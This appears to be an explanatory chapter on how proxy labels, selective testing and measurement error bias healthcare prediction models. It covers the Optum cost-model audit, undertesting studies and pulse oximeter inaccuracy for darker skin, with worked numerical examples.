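Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the manufacturer, but news reports identified it as Optum, a business of the insurance group UnitedHealth. According to Healthcare Finance News, Optum welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions misleading. Optum added that the score was only one of many things meant to guide the choice of patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. A report in the AI Incident Database also quotes this statement.

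The hospital's enrolment records allow a test of the claim about doctors. Of the patients it enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same score would have given 18.3%, so doctors' judgement made little difference, and the small gap could easily be chance. If the hospital had instead picked the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each score, 26.9% would have been Black. Doctors at other hospitals might correct more of the skew.

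The defence about purpose is that a model should be judged on what it was built to predict. A thermometer, for example, isn't biased just because it doesn't measure blood pressure. If the manufacturer built the model to predict cost, and it did so equally well for Black and White patients, then perhaps the model was fine and the hospital misused it.

Obermeyer and colleagues agree that, measured against cost, "one could call the algorithm unbiased", and they consider cost a reasonable label for a programme that partly aims to save money. But they argue that the model's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. Its scores therefore have to match health, and they can't match both health and cost in both groups when the health system spends less on equally ill Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) calls this "proxy failure" and denies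 that it was model bias in the conventional sense, but the score is still an inaccurate measure of need even if the error lies in the label.

So how we judge the model depends on what its score is for. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for next year needs to predict cost. For that purpose, cost is both the label and the true condition, and the model did well.

Total cost is a doubtful label even if the programme exists to save money, which is the assumption most favourable to Optum. Care management can't prevent all spending. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A programme meant to save money should therefore look for avoidable costs. In the label experiment, the model trained on avoidable costs found 21.5% of them, compared with 18.7%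 for the model trained on total cost. Its top group was also 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% for the total-cost model.

None of the three labels is quite right if the aim is to help the people who would benefit most. A patient with six stable conditions may gain less from a nurse's calls than a patient with two that are out of control. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. This is plausible, but it is a causal claim that the label experiment did not test. The audit shows that the cost model was biased as a measure of illness, but not that 26.7%, or any other figure, is the correct share of Black patients in the programme.

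Even when a model is meant to predict spending, past spending may be the wrong target. The US government's Medicare programme pays private health plans according to the predicted spending on their members. If doctors have spent too little on some group, accurate predictions will keep the payments for that group low. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes a proposal to set fairer spending targets and two algorithms for reaching them. How much the government should spend on each group is a policy question that cannot be settled by measuring predictive accuracy.

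### Why ordinary checks miss it

A proxy label is harder to notice than a shortage of data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) make this point about mismeasured proxies in general in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. In the cost model, the problem was hard to notice because the predictions matched the label in both groups. The Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, had evaluated ten of the most widely used models of this kind, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A model could pass that test because it was built to predict cost, which also made it a poor guide to need.

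Detecting this problem requires a second measure of health. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) suggests that health systems do a "proxy audit" before they start using a model, to check what the label measures and for whom. Linking insurance claims to clinical records and comparing groups at the same score would have revealed the skew in advance. This would not have guaranteed equal access, because whether patients take up a place also depends on trust, language and whether the programme can reach them.

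Such a check may not need many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) tests a tool called AEquity on the same three labels: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The tool could identify the least biased label with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. But someone still had to propose chronic conditions as a label and have the data to count them.

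### Stroke, diabetes and hospital visits

A diagnosis is also a proxy for illness, but it is easier than cost to mistake for the illness itself. The stroke model mentioned earlier, from a 2017 paper by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, was trained to predict recorded strokes, and its predictors included sinusitis and colon cancer screening. In someone who rarely sees a doctor, a mild stroke can be mistaken for a dizzy spell and never recorded, so some of what the model learned as stroke risk may have been a tendency to seek care.

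Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that such models can magnify existing errors as well as repeat them. If a hospital used the stroke score to decide whom to scan, it would scan more of the frequent visitors, find more of their mild strokes and add those to the next training set. The recorded difference between them and everyone else would then grow. The "moral hazard" in the paper's title is the economists' term for using more care because an insurer pays for it. In a model trained on records, that extra use can look like extra illness. The size of the effect for stroke is uncertain because nobody has a list of unrecorded strokes.

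*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses data that include both people's diabetes diagnoses and whether they actually had the disease, so the two can be compared directly. Models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes. More surprisingly, adding insurance status as a feature made the predictions of actual diabetes worse. Insurance helps people get a diagnosis, so a model given insurance status can learn to assign uninsured people a lower risk even when they are just as likely to be ill.

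Leaving out insurance status helped in that example, but leaving out a sensitive feature doesn't always help. The cost model never used race, but it used detailed records of earlier spending and care, which already reflected the difference in how much care Black and White patients received.

Models that predict how often people will use care have a similar problem, because a person who needed a doctor but never saw one counts as zero visits. Lee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, studied 55,698 people aged 45 or over. In the poorest fifth, 12.0% reported needing care and not getting it, compared with 5.6% in the richest. They trained one model on everyone and another only on people without unmet need. The model trained on everyone predicted 137,488 outpatient visits, almost exactly the number recorded.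 The other model predicted 8.9% more visits overall, and 28% more hospital admissions among the poorest two fifths.

These increases are weaker evidence than they look. By definition, the 4,421 people with unmet need had not seen any health professional, so removing them leaves the same number of visits divided among 8% fewer people. This alone raises the average by 8.6%. The 28% increase in predicted admissions for poorer people is harder to explain. Those without unmet need had about 0.063 admissions per person. At that rate, the whole poorer group would have roughly 1,430 admissions, which is about what the first model predicted, but the second model predicted 1,820. Much of the increase may therefore be an error in the second model. Lee and colleagues caution that they have not shown this model to be more accurate or fairer. The survey does establish that unmet need is more common among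 poorer people.

### What has changed since 2019

Within a day of the cost audit, on October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). The letter told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). Meanwhile, Obermeyer and colleagues had begun working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped a future version would use a better label.

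More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He gave no count, so the testimony doesn't show how much of the market had changed. He also stressed that race is only one case, because a cost model will underestimate the needs of poorer, rural and less-educated patients too if they face barriers to care.

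His proposed remedy was about honesty in selling. A developer whose model predicts cost should not be able to advertise it as predicting "health needs", which according to Obermeyer many developers did. Buyers such as Medicare could then test the predictions against the stated target, overall and in each group, without seeing the code. (Obermeyer co-founded a company that runs such tests, which it offered free of charge with charitable funding.)

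In June 2026, Obermeyer appeared on a podcast from KFF, an American health policy organisation, to discuss how far the industry had come since his study. According to the summary of KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), the context around the data determines whether AI is useful and fair.

Earlier that month, Optum's chief executive, Patrick Conway, gave an interview for the same series. In KFF's *Is AI Better for Patients?* (2026), he describes a review board that puts patients' safety and quality of care first, and a rule that a clinician must approve any decision to refuse or redirect care. He recalls that Medicare's quality measures relied on claims because outcome data were too expensive to collect, and he expects AI to remove that obstacle. If he is right, developers will lose one practical excuse for predicting cost. But he does not discuss the 2019 audit or say what outcome Optum's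 models now predict, and a review board could still approve a model that predicts cost instead of health.

The industry also has reasons to keep predicting money. Toyin Ajayi, who runs Cityblock Health, a care provider for people on low incomes, estimates in KFF's *AI: Show Me the Outcomes* (2026) that about 60% of investment in healthcare AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment (adjusting payments for how ill patients are). In much of that work, money is the right thing to predict. The danger comes when a health system uses a score built for payment to decide which patients get a nurse.

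## When only tested patients can have a recorded disease

A hospital that predicts a diagnosis instead of cost still depends on its doctors' decisions, because many diagnoses require a test that someone has to order. Denise has a recorded diagnosis and her equally ill workmate doesn't, because only Denise had a doctor who ordered a blood test.

Labels are selective when they exist only for patients who were the subject of a certain decision, in this case to order a test. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new way of making decisions come from the old way it is meant to improve. The intensive-care records analysed in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) show whether a patient had a raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, only if a clinician ordered the blood test within 24 hours.

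Analysts can leave untested patients out of the training data or count them as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) reports that developers of many sepsis and hospital infection models count them as healthy. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients may work only for similar patients, who are often a small fraction of the people in a hospital. The choice can determine which group of patients appears to be at higher risk.

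### One set of records, two opposite errors

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, all with the same recorded features. In each group, 100 patients have the disease, so the true risk is 10%. The test is always correct, but doctors order it less often in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients who get a test | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Healthy patients who get a test | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
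| Recorded risk, counting the untested as healthy | 80 / 1,000 = 8% | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Recorded risk, leaving out the untested | 80 / 260 = 31% | 50 / 95 = 53% |

Group B looks healthier than group A if analysts count untested patients as healthy, and much sicker if analysts exclude them. A perfect learning algorithm would reproduce either error, so both are data bias.

Counting the untested as healthy multiplies the true risk by the share of sick patients who get a test, which is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Leaving them out makes the result depend on how strongly doctors favour sick patients when they choose whom to test:

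odds of disease among the tested = odds among all patients × (share of the sick tested / share of the healthy tested)

The odds of disease among all patients are 100 to 900, or 1/9, in both groups. In group A, doctors test 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, a ratio of 4, so the odds among tested patients are 4/9 (a risk of 31%). In group B, they test 50% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, a ratio of 10, so the odds are 10/9 (53%). Doctors miss more of the sick in group B, but they also test so few healthy people that a larger share of the tested patients are sick.

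### Unequal testing and undertesting

Chang and colleagues introduced the term "disparate censorship" for unequal testing rates, here 26% in group A and 9.5% in group B. (Statisticians call a value censored when it exists but is not observed.) Undertesting means less testing of one group than another among patients at the same level of risk. Doctors presumably order fewer troponin tests for 20-year-olds than for 70-year-olds, which is unequal testing but need not be undertesting. Doctors could also test two groups at the same overall rate and still undertest one of them, if that group had twice as much disease.

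Chang and colleagues define undertesting formally. If r is a patient's risk, doctors undertest group 1 relative to group 0 when

∫ max(0, P(tested | r, group 0) − P(tested | r, group 1)) dr > 0

The "max" keeps extra tests at one level of risk from cancelling out missing tests at another. Doctors can therefore undertest each group relative to the other, for example by testing fewer women than men at high risk and fewer men than women at low risk. Missing tests matter most for labels when they would have found disease, since an untested healthy patient still gets the right label.

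### The older problem of verification bias

Medical researchers knew about this problem from studies of the accuracy of diagnostic tests long before they used machine learning. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. If no man below the threshold has a biopsy, every recorded cancer is in a man with a high PSA, and the blood test seems to catch 100% of cancers.

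This is verification bias. Usually a few people with a negative result also have the definitive test. Researchers who analyse only the people who had the definitive test overestimate the sensitivity of the test being evaluated and underestimate its specificity, the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears (explained in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*). *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias, and another review that found it in 31 of 33 studies of coronary artery disease.

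Verification bias distorts the evaluation of a test, while selective labels can also distort the training of a model. In verification bias, the result of the test under study largely determines who gets a biopsy. Selective labels arise when doctors choose whom to test based on everything they can see and hear, much of which nobody writes down.

Researchers sometimes use another method to check patients who didn't have the definitive test. One study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) included 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 had angiography, the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of an embolism appeared later. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification. Every patient gets a label, but the labels don't all mean the same thing, and the resulting bias can go in either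 direction.

### When bias against a group raises its scores

"Bias in, bias out" is a common saying about algorithms. By this logic, if doctors neglect group B, a model trained on their records should neglect it too. The figure of 53% is a counterexample, and Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that it is no accident. They call the effect "bias reversal", and their theorem rests on three assumptions:

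1. The label exists only if a decision-maker acts, and analysts train the model only on those cases.
2. The decision-maker judges risk accurately but applies a different threshold to one group. Economists call this taste-based discrimination.
3. The decision-maker sees something relevant that the records leave out.

The main example is policing, where officers search pedestrians who seem likely to be carrying something illegal, and the label records whether the search found anything. An officer searches a White pedestrian if the chance of a find is at least c, and a Black pedestrian if it is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officer's bias. The theorem shows that as τ grows, the model's predicted risk for Black pedestrians falls or stays the same, while its predictions for White pedestrians don't change.

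Unbiased officers search only people who act suspiciously. The data don't record that behaviour, so the people searched are riskier than others with the same recorded features. Biased officers also search Black pedestrians who are doing nothing suspicious. Those searches are less often successful, which lowers the predicted risk for Black pedestrians. If officers searched every Black pedestrian, there would be no selection and the model would learn the true rate for that group.

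In medicine, bias against a group usually means fewer tests, and a high score brings help rather than a police search. Rambachan and Roth's hiring example therefore fits medicine better than their policing example. A biased manager demands more of Black applicants, so the few who get jobs are unusually productive, and a model trained on employees' performance then favours Black applicants.

Suppose that the two groups of patients vary in the same way in how ill they look, which the doctor sees but doesn't record.

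| How the patient looks | Patients | Sick | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 95 | 50 | 53% |
| Doubtful | 165 | 30 | 18% |
| Well | 740 | 20 | 3% |

Suppose doctors test patients in group A whose risk is at least 10%, but test patients in group B only if their risk is at least 30%. They then test everyone in group A who looks alarming or doubtful, but only those in group B who look alarming, which gives the counts in the first table. If the doctors were fairer and also tested the doubtful patients in group B, the predicted risk for group B would fall from 53% to 31%. If they tested everyone, it would fall to the correct value, 10%.

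So a hospital that gave extra care to the patients with the highest scores would give more of it to the group its doctors had neglected, even though the two groups are equally ill. Rambachan and Roth point out that scores can favour a group and still be inaccurate. Here the model overestimates risk by 43 percentage points in group B and by 21 in group A, and the doctors' bias has made the error larger.

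"Bias in, bias out" holds again if analysts either train the model to predict the doctor's decision or count untested patients as healthy.

| What the model predicts | Patients in the training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Tested patients only | 31% | 53% |
| Whether a doctor orders the test | Everyone | 26% | 9.5% |
| A positive test, counting the untested as healthy | Everyone | 8% | 5% |

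When the model predicts disease in tested patients, the doctors' bias affects only who is in the sample, but in the other two rows the bias changes the label. Rambachan and Roth note that counting missing results as negative is common in some medical applications, and cite Mullainathan and Obermeyer's stroke model as an example.

They also ran a simulation on records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police. They deleted some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias, and treated the officers' stated reasons for a stop as the unrecorded information. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on searched people placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. This confirms that the theorem works with real features and a simple model. It is weak evidence about real officers, because the researchers created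 the bias themselves.

The assumption about thresholds is the one most likely to fail in medicine. Doctors may fail to recognise illness in group B, rather than require stronger signs of it before testing. Suppose they read the signs so badly in group B that the 95 patients they test are effectively chosen at random. About 10% of those patients will be sick, so a model trained on tested patients predicts a risk of 10% for group B and 31% for group A, which puts the neglected group at a disadvantage after all. Rambachan and Roth prove that their result holds despite some random error in the decision-maker's judgement, but they accept that stereotypes, or judgement that is noisier for one group, could lead to other conclusions.

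The third assumption can fail too. If doctors knew nothing beyond the recorded features, tested patients would be just as ill as untested patients with the same features, and leaving out the untested would cause no bias. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) make this more optimistic assumption for a method that models the testing decision. They warn that even then, a model trained only on tested patients has few examples of the kinds of patients doctors rarely test.

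### When undertesting spoils the ranking

Chang and colleagues study models that count untested patients as healthy. In their causal model, a patient's features influence both the illness and the doctor's decision to test. The patient's group also influences the decision, and may influence the features or the illness. The label is 1 only if the patient is sick and gets a test. The researchers assume that the test is accurate and that the features include every direct cause of the illness, so doctors have no information beyond the features that would help predict it.

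They ask when such a model ranks patients worse in one group than in another, and the answer depends on how the groups differ. They compare the AUC within each group, and also a cross-group AUC, which is the chance that a sick patient from one group scores higher than a healthy patient from the other.

If the groups have the same mix of features, and the same features carry the same risk in both, undertesting doesn't make the model less accurate for one group than the other. The model can't distinguish the groups, so it makes the same mistakes in both.

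The groups may instead differ in how common high-risk features are. Under their assumptions, undertesting the lower-risk group then preserves the ranking, but undertesting the higher-risk group can distort it. Suppose doctors test 80% of the lower-risk group and 20% of the higher-risk group. Among patients whose features imply a 20% risk, only a tenth belong to the higher-risk group, so doctors test 74% of them and the recorded risk is 14.8%. Among patients with a 40% risk, nine tenths belong to the higher-risk group, so doctors test only 26% of them and the recorded risk is 10.4%. The model therefore ranks patients with a 40% risk below those with a 20% risk. If the two testing rates were swapped, the recorded risks would be 5.2% for the 20% patients and 29.6% for the 40% patients, and the ranking would be correct.

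Finally, the same features may indicate different risks in different groups, as when heart attacks produce different symptoms in women and men. Chang and colleagues prove that the ranking stays correct if doctors choose whom to test in each group by the same combination of signs that determines illness in that group. If doctors look for the typical male symptoms in everyone, they miss women whose risk is high for other reasons, and the ranking can become less accurate.

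Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten features that add up to a score, and everyone with a score above 5 is sick. Doctors test everyone above a threshold and 5% of the rest. The researchers raised the threshold for one group in steps from 5 to 7, trained models on 100 simulated datasets of 2,000 patients each, and compared the predictions with whether each patient was actually sick. Both gaps grew as undertesting of the higher-risk group increased. When the lower-risk group was undertested instead, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01 and the cross-group gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, close to the results of models trained on the true labels.

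The gaps in that experiment also depend on the limited training data. At every score, at least 5% of sick patients have a positive label, and healthy patients never do, so a perfect learner with unlimited records would rank every sick patient above every healthy one. Disease is nearly always less predictable than in the simulation, and then even a perfect learner can rank patients in the wrong order, as in the example with recorded risks of 14.8% and 10.4%.

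A model can rank patients perfectly and still badly underestimate their risk. In a simulated group with a threshold of 7, a patient with a score of 6 is certainly sick, but doctors test only 5% of such patients. A perfect learner given the patient's group predicts a risk of 5%. Healthy patients get 0%, so the order is right and the AUC is 1. But a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would treat none of the patients with a score of 6.

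### Testing rates in real hospitals

Chang and colleagues looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston teaching hospital that researchers often use to train models. They compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients, and counted how many in each group included each test at least once.

| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
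| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Basic metabolic panel (blood salts, sugar and kidney function) | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Blood culture (for infection) | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| BNP (for heart failure) | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Troponin (for heart damage) | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| D-dimer (for blood clots) | 0.21% | 0.25% |

Black patients had significantly lower testing rates for seven of the nine tests in the full comparison. The differences for troponin and D-dimer could be due to chance.

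Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these figures establish unequal testing but not undertesting, because the two groups of patients may have come to hospital with different illnesses. A follow-up study, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), examined about 878,000 emergency visits at the same Boston hospital and one in Michigan. At both hospitals, the median White patient was nine years older than the median Black patient. The researchers then paired visits by Black and White patients who had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency).

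In Boston, the gap in testing for blood counts fell from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. The gap reversed for troponin, with doctors testing 19.3% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients. Smaller gaps remained for metabolic panels (1.5 points) and blood cultures (0.9). The results in Michigan were similar. Nurses might rate Black patients as less urgent than equally ill White patients, which would hide some undertesting, but the results hardly changed when the researchers left the triage score out of the matching.

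The remaining gaps in testing would have a modest effect on labels if sick and healthy patients were equally likely to miss a test. In the matched Boston visits, 9.5% of Black patients and 10.3% of White patients had a blood culture. If both groups had the same rate of infection, the recorded rate would then be about 8% lower for Black patients in relative terms. The effect would be larger if the missing tests were mostly among sick patients, and there would be none if the extra cultures among White patients were all unnecessary. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues could not tell whether Black patients were undertested or White patients were overtested, which would take evidence about who was ill from a source other than the test.

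### Following the patients nobody tested

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019), a study of heart attacks, found such evidence in 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. After 2.9% of these visits, doctors ordered a stress test or a cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. Of the tested patients, 14.6% later received a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers took as the sign of a blockage.

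They trained a model to predict this outcome from 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit. "Undertesting" has a slightly different meaning here. It means that patients who would benefit from a test don't get one, whatever group they belong to.

The model's predictions were too high for untested patients. Tests had found 266 blockages among the patients held back for evaluation. The model predicted that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would find 2,738 more. For some patients, the researchers also had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which doctors had seen but which was not among the model's inputs. Adding the ECGs lowered the predicted risk for every untested patient in the highest-risk group. Doctors had good reasons for not testing many of these people, so a model trained only on tested patients overestimated their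 risk, as in the worked example.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to identify patients who might have needed a test, and then checked what happened to them. Over the next 30 days, 1.1% of eligible untested patients had a serious event: a late diagnosis of heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% did. Guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%.

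Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious event. If doctors had recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

The strongest evidence comes from chance differences between shifts. Some emergency teams test more than others, and patients don't choose which team is on duty. On average, arriving during a shift that tested more made no significant difference to health. But among the highest-risk patients, the death rate over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third, lower for those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts. This supports the claim that the missing tests mattered, although the teams might have differed in other ways.

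Doctors also overtested. The researchers estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Doctors gave too much weight to chest pain, the best-known symptom, and relied on a simpler picture of risk than the data supported. If blockages without chest pain are more common in one group of patients, this habit would leave more of that group's blockages undiagnosed, even though doctors applied the same rule to everyone. The study did not test for such differences between groups.

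The estimated number of missing tests ranged from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors ordered, depending on the assumptions. An analysis of 4.4 million Medicare visits also found both overtesting and undertesting, but it used insurance claims, which contain no ECGs or laboratory values.

### A model that works only on tested patients

Selective testing can also lead a model to treat a reassuring sign as dangerous. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that read ECGs to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show clearly on an ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal one.

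Suppose that 5% of patients have a blockage that doesn't show on an ECG, and that this rate is the same for patients with normal and alarming ECGs. Among 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, doctors catheterise half of the 50 who have such a blockage, because of their pain or a blood test, and only 2% of the other 950. That makes 25 hidden blockages among 44 tested patients, or 57%. Among 1,000 patients with alarming ECGs, doctors catheterise 90% of those with a hidden blockage and 60% of the rest, which makes 45 hidden blockages among 615 tested patients, or 7%. Hidden blockages are therefore about eight times as common in tested patients with normal ECGs as in those with alarming ones, although the rates are equal in the whole population. A model trained on the tested patients will predict a higher risk of blockage when the ECG is normal, unless the blockages that do show on an ECG outweigh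 this effect.

To look for this effect, Schubert and colleagues further trained three existing ECG models on 2,437 emergency visits that led to catheterisation, to predict whether the patient would have a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models reached AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. The researchers then applied them to 65,854 visits without any such testing and checked the scores against serious heart events and deaths over 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, a failure that an evaluation on tested patients alone would have missed.

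They also trained separate models for different forms of the disease, using 14,367 ECGs from Chongqing, China. Every patient in that dataset had undergone angiography. They then tested these models on the American patients. The table gives the AUC for serious events within 30 days.

| What the model learned to predict | Catheterised patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.633 | 0.709 |
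| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |

Among untested patients, the 10% with the lowest scores for unstable angina had an event rate of 34.3%, and the 10% with the highest scores had a rate of 5.7%. The model trained on all forms together gave high scores both to patients with ECG signs of a heart attack and to patients with unremarkable ECGs, and was almost useless overall.

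Schubert and colleagues attribute these reversals to selective testing combined with disease that the ECG can't show. Their simulation shows that this combination can cause a reversal. When testing was highly selective, the AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once hidden cases made up 35% to 40% of all cases. But the reversals in the hospital data could also have other causes. The unstable angina model already did worse than chance among catheterised patients, so moving from tested to untested patients can't be the whole reason. About 15% of the Chongqing ECGs came from patients with an acute heart attack, and a model that has to tell unstable angina apart from everything else may learn to give heart attacks low scores.

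The three models trained on the American patients were also evaluated against a different outcome in each group, which is another case of differential verification. The outcome was a stent or surgery in tested patients and a serious event or death in untested ones. A death within 30 days may have nothing to do with a missed blockage, and some missed blockages cause no event in that time. The results clearly show that good performance in tested patients did not carry over to untested ones, but it is less clear how much of that failure was due to selective testing.

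## Instruments, expert ratings and notes that err more for some patients

Testing everyone would remove the bias from selective testing, but the records would still be only as accurate as the tests. Some instruments are less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. The same can be true of experts who grade X-rays and doctors who write down what patients say.

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Write X* for the true value of a feature, just as Y* stands for the true condition. The error depends on the group if patients with the same true value have different chances of getting a given recorded value:

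P(X | X*, group A) ≠ P(X | X*, group B)

The same definition applies to a label, with Y and Y* in place of X and X*. It compares patients with equal true values because a group with more lung disease will have lower oxygen readings even on a perfect instrument.

### The same error in a feature and in a label

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 hospital patients, of whom 200 have low blood oxygen. A device detects 180 of these patients in group A but only 120 in group B, and it never gives a false alarm. In both groups, 40% of the patients with low oxygen get seriously worse within a day, compared with 5% of the others.

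The hospital could use the reading as a feature to predict who will get worse. A low reading means a 40% risk in either group, and the model learns this correctly. For a normal reading, it learns the average risk across both groups, 7.1%. But the patients with normal readings include 20 in group A and 80 in group B whose low oxygen went undetected, and the model gives all 100 the same 7.1% risk as patients whose oxygen is normal.

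The hospital could instead use the reading as a label and predict low oxygen from other data, such as breathing rate. If those data reveal the patient's group, a perfect learner predicts an average risk of 18% in group A and 12% in group B, because it also learns the device's misses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading as a feature: predicted risk of getting worse after a normal reading | 7.1% | 7.1% |
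| Share of these patients who do get worse | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Reading as a label: average predicted risk of low oxygen | 18% | 12% |
| Share of patients with low oxygen | 20% | 20% |

When the error is in a feature, analysts can find it by comparing predictions with labels within each group, because the labels are correct. For example, the model might predict that 110 patients in group B will get worse when 120 do. When the error is in the label, predictions and labels match perfectly in both groups, so this comparison doesn't reveal the error.

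Finding an error in a feature doesn't fully correct it. If the analysts added each patient's group to the model, the predicted risk after a normal reading in group B would rise to 8.2%, which is correct on average. But the 80 patients with undetected low oxygen would also get a predicted risk of 8.2%, when their actual risk is 40%.

A device can also be right on average in both groups but less consistent in one. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the share of the variation in readings that reflects real differences between patients is

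λ = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose true oxygen levels have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in group A and 3 points in group B. Then λ is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. With bell-shaped distributions, a reading 6 points below average suggests a true value 4.8 points below average in group A, but only 3 points below in group B. A model that gives the reading the same weight in both groups will be wrong in at least one of them.

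### Why a pulse oximeter can read too high

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in arterial blood is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light than haemoglobin without it, and more infrared. Arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the part of the signal that pulses comes mainly from arterial blood. The device calculates

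R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

and converts R into a percentage using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to measurements on volunteers. A lower R means more oxygen.

Melanin, the skin pigment, doesn't pulse, so dividing by the steady signal should cancel its effect, but in practice some of the effect remains. One explanation is that the red lamp gives off a narrow band of wavelengths rather than a single one. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths most, so the light that gets through has a slightly longer average wavelength, at which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. This lowers R and raises the reading.

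A manufacturer could correct for this if enough of the volunteers had dark skin. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw to early calibration on groups that were not diverse enough.

### Checking the readings against arterial blood

A blood sample from an artery gives a more accurate value, but taking one is painful and slow. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial samples taken within ten minutes. They looked at readings of 92% to 96%, which seem acceptable, and counted how often the true value was below 88%, which is dangerously low. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the true value was that low for 11.7% of 749 readings from Black patients and 3.6% of 2,778 readings from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures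 were 17.0% and 6.2%.

Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, using 87,971 hospital encounters from five databases. They used the first arterial sample from each encounter and counted cases of hidden low oxygen, where the oximeter showed 88% or more but the true value was below 88%. This occurred in 6.8% of encounters with Black patients and 4.9% of those with White patients. The gap is smaller than in the 2020 study, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Wong and colleagues also included very high readings.

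In the same study, the risk of hidden low oxygen reached 5% at a reading of 94% for White patients, 95% for Asian patients, and 97% for Black and Hispanic patients. So a reading of 95% was less reassuring for a Black patient than for a White one. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from American veterans' hospitals, found the same problem outside intensive care. Black patients' readings there were more biased and less consistent.

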